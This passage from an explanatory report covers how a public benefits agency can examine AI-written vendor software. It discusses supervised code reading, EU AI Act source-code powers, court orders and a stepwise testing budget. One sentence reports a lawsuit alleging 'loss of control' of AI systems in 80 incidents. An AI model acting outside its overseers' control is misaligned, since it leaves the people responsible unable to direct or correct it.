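- Two named readers get accounts that open only the folders for claims and login.
- The accounts stop working on the last evening.
- The vendor logs which files the readers open, and the readers take away notes but no code.
- Everyone plans as if somebody will steal a reader's password, so the password works only on one computer in the vendor's office.

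Google supported the project, and the paper leaves out access by government regulators. It covers closed AI models rather than ordinary software. Its definition of the fullest access includes a model's weights, architecture, training data and development documents, but not the source code of products built on the model. Rules like the four above would still address many of a vendor's honest objections, and they take little to adopt.

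### Legal powers to demand source code

Two articles of the EU's AI Act mention access to source code. Article 74 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, may see the source code after a reasoned request, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies. They must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

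Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if it can't tell from the documents it has obtained whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

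These powers don't help much with AI-written software. AI-written code is still ordinary code, so the shop's invoice page isn't an AI system and Article 74 doesn't apply to it. The benefits agency couldn't use either article itself, though it could complain to the national authority if the website used AI to decide claims. An authority that got the code would have trouble matching it to the running program, as the Huawei centre did. Most duties that Article 74 would enforce don't apply yet, and the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026. No public case appears to have used either article to obtain source code.

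Courts can also order a company to produce code during a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and such a case could bring internal records before a judge. That would take years, and a protective order would probably keep most of the material secret.

Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. The one between the US, Mexico and Canada forbids them to require it as a condition for selling software in their markets, except for specific investigations. The ban doesn't apply to a government's own purchases, so a contract is often the simplest way for an agency to get access.

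### A choice for an agency with little money and no right to the code

Suppose the benefits agency has €20,000, which pays for 20 days of an outside specialist's time at €1,000 a day. Its contract gives it no right to see the vendor's source code. It could take these steps in order and stop when the remaining risk seems acceptable.

1. Benefits staff write down the few failures that would do serious harm, such as one claimant reading another's file or a wrong payment. They add 20 worked examples with the correct amounts. This needs no specialist.
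2. The agency gets the vendor's written permission to test, since unauthorised attempts to open other people's files may be illegal. The specialist spends five days writing tests that use invented claimants, and the agency runs them against the live site every week. If the vendor refuses permission, the agency goes straight to the last step.
3. The agency asks for a signed answer to a few factual questions. How many changes to login and payments did the vendor release last quarter, how many had no human reviewer, and which faults did users find first? Vague answers are a reason to spend more of the budget on the next two steps.
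4. The vendor adds the basic tests to its main repository and sends a signed result for every release. The specialist spends three days checking that the tests fail when the vendor removes the protection, and setting up the comparison with the live site. If the vendor won't run them, the agency keeps running its own and asks for notice of major changes.
5. The specialist spends six days reading the code for login and claims under supervision, and two days writing up the findings. If the vendor refuses, the agency can spend those eight days on attacking a test copy of the site. That will miss some faults that are visible only in the code, but it does examine the running program.
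6. The last four days are for repeating the tests after a major change.
7. At renewal, when the vendor wants a signature, the agency asks for the rights it lacks. These are supervised reading once a year, notice of major changes, permission to publish its conclusions, and a copy of the code with an independent holder who releases it if the vendor goes bankrupt. Somebody should build the program from that copy once, to prove that it is complete.

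If a vendor refuses every request, the agency has to decide without evidence. It can then reduce the possible harm by keeping bank details and medical records off the site, and start looking for another supplier before the contract ends.
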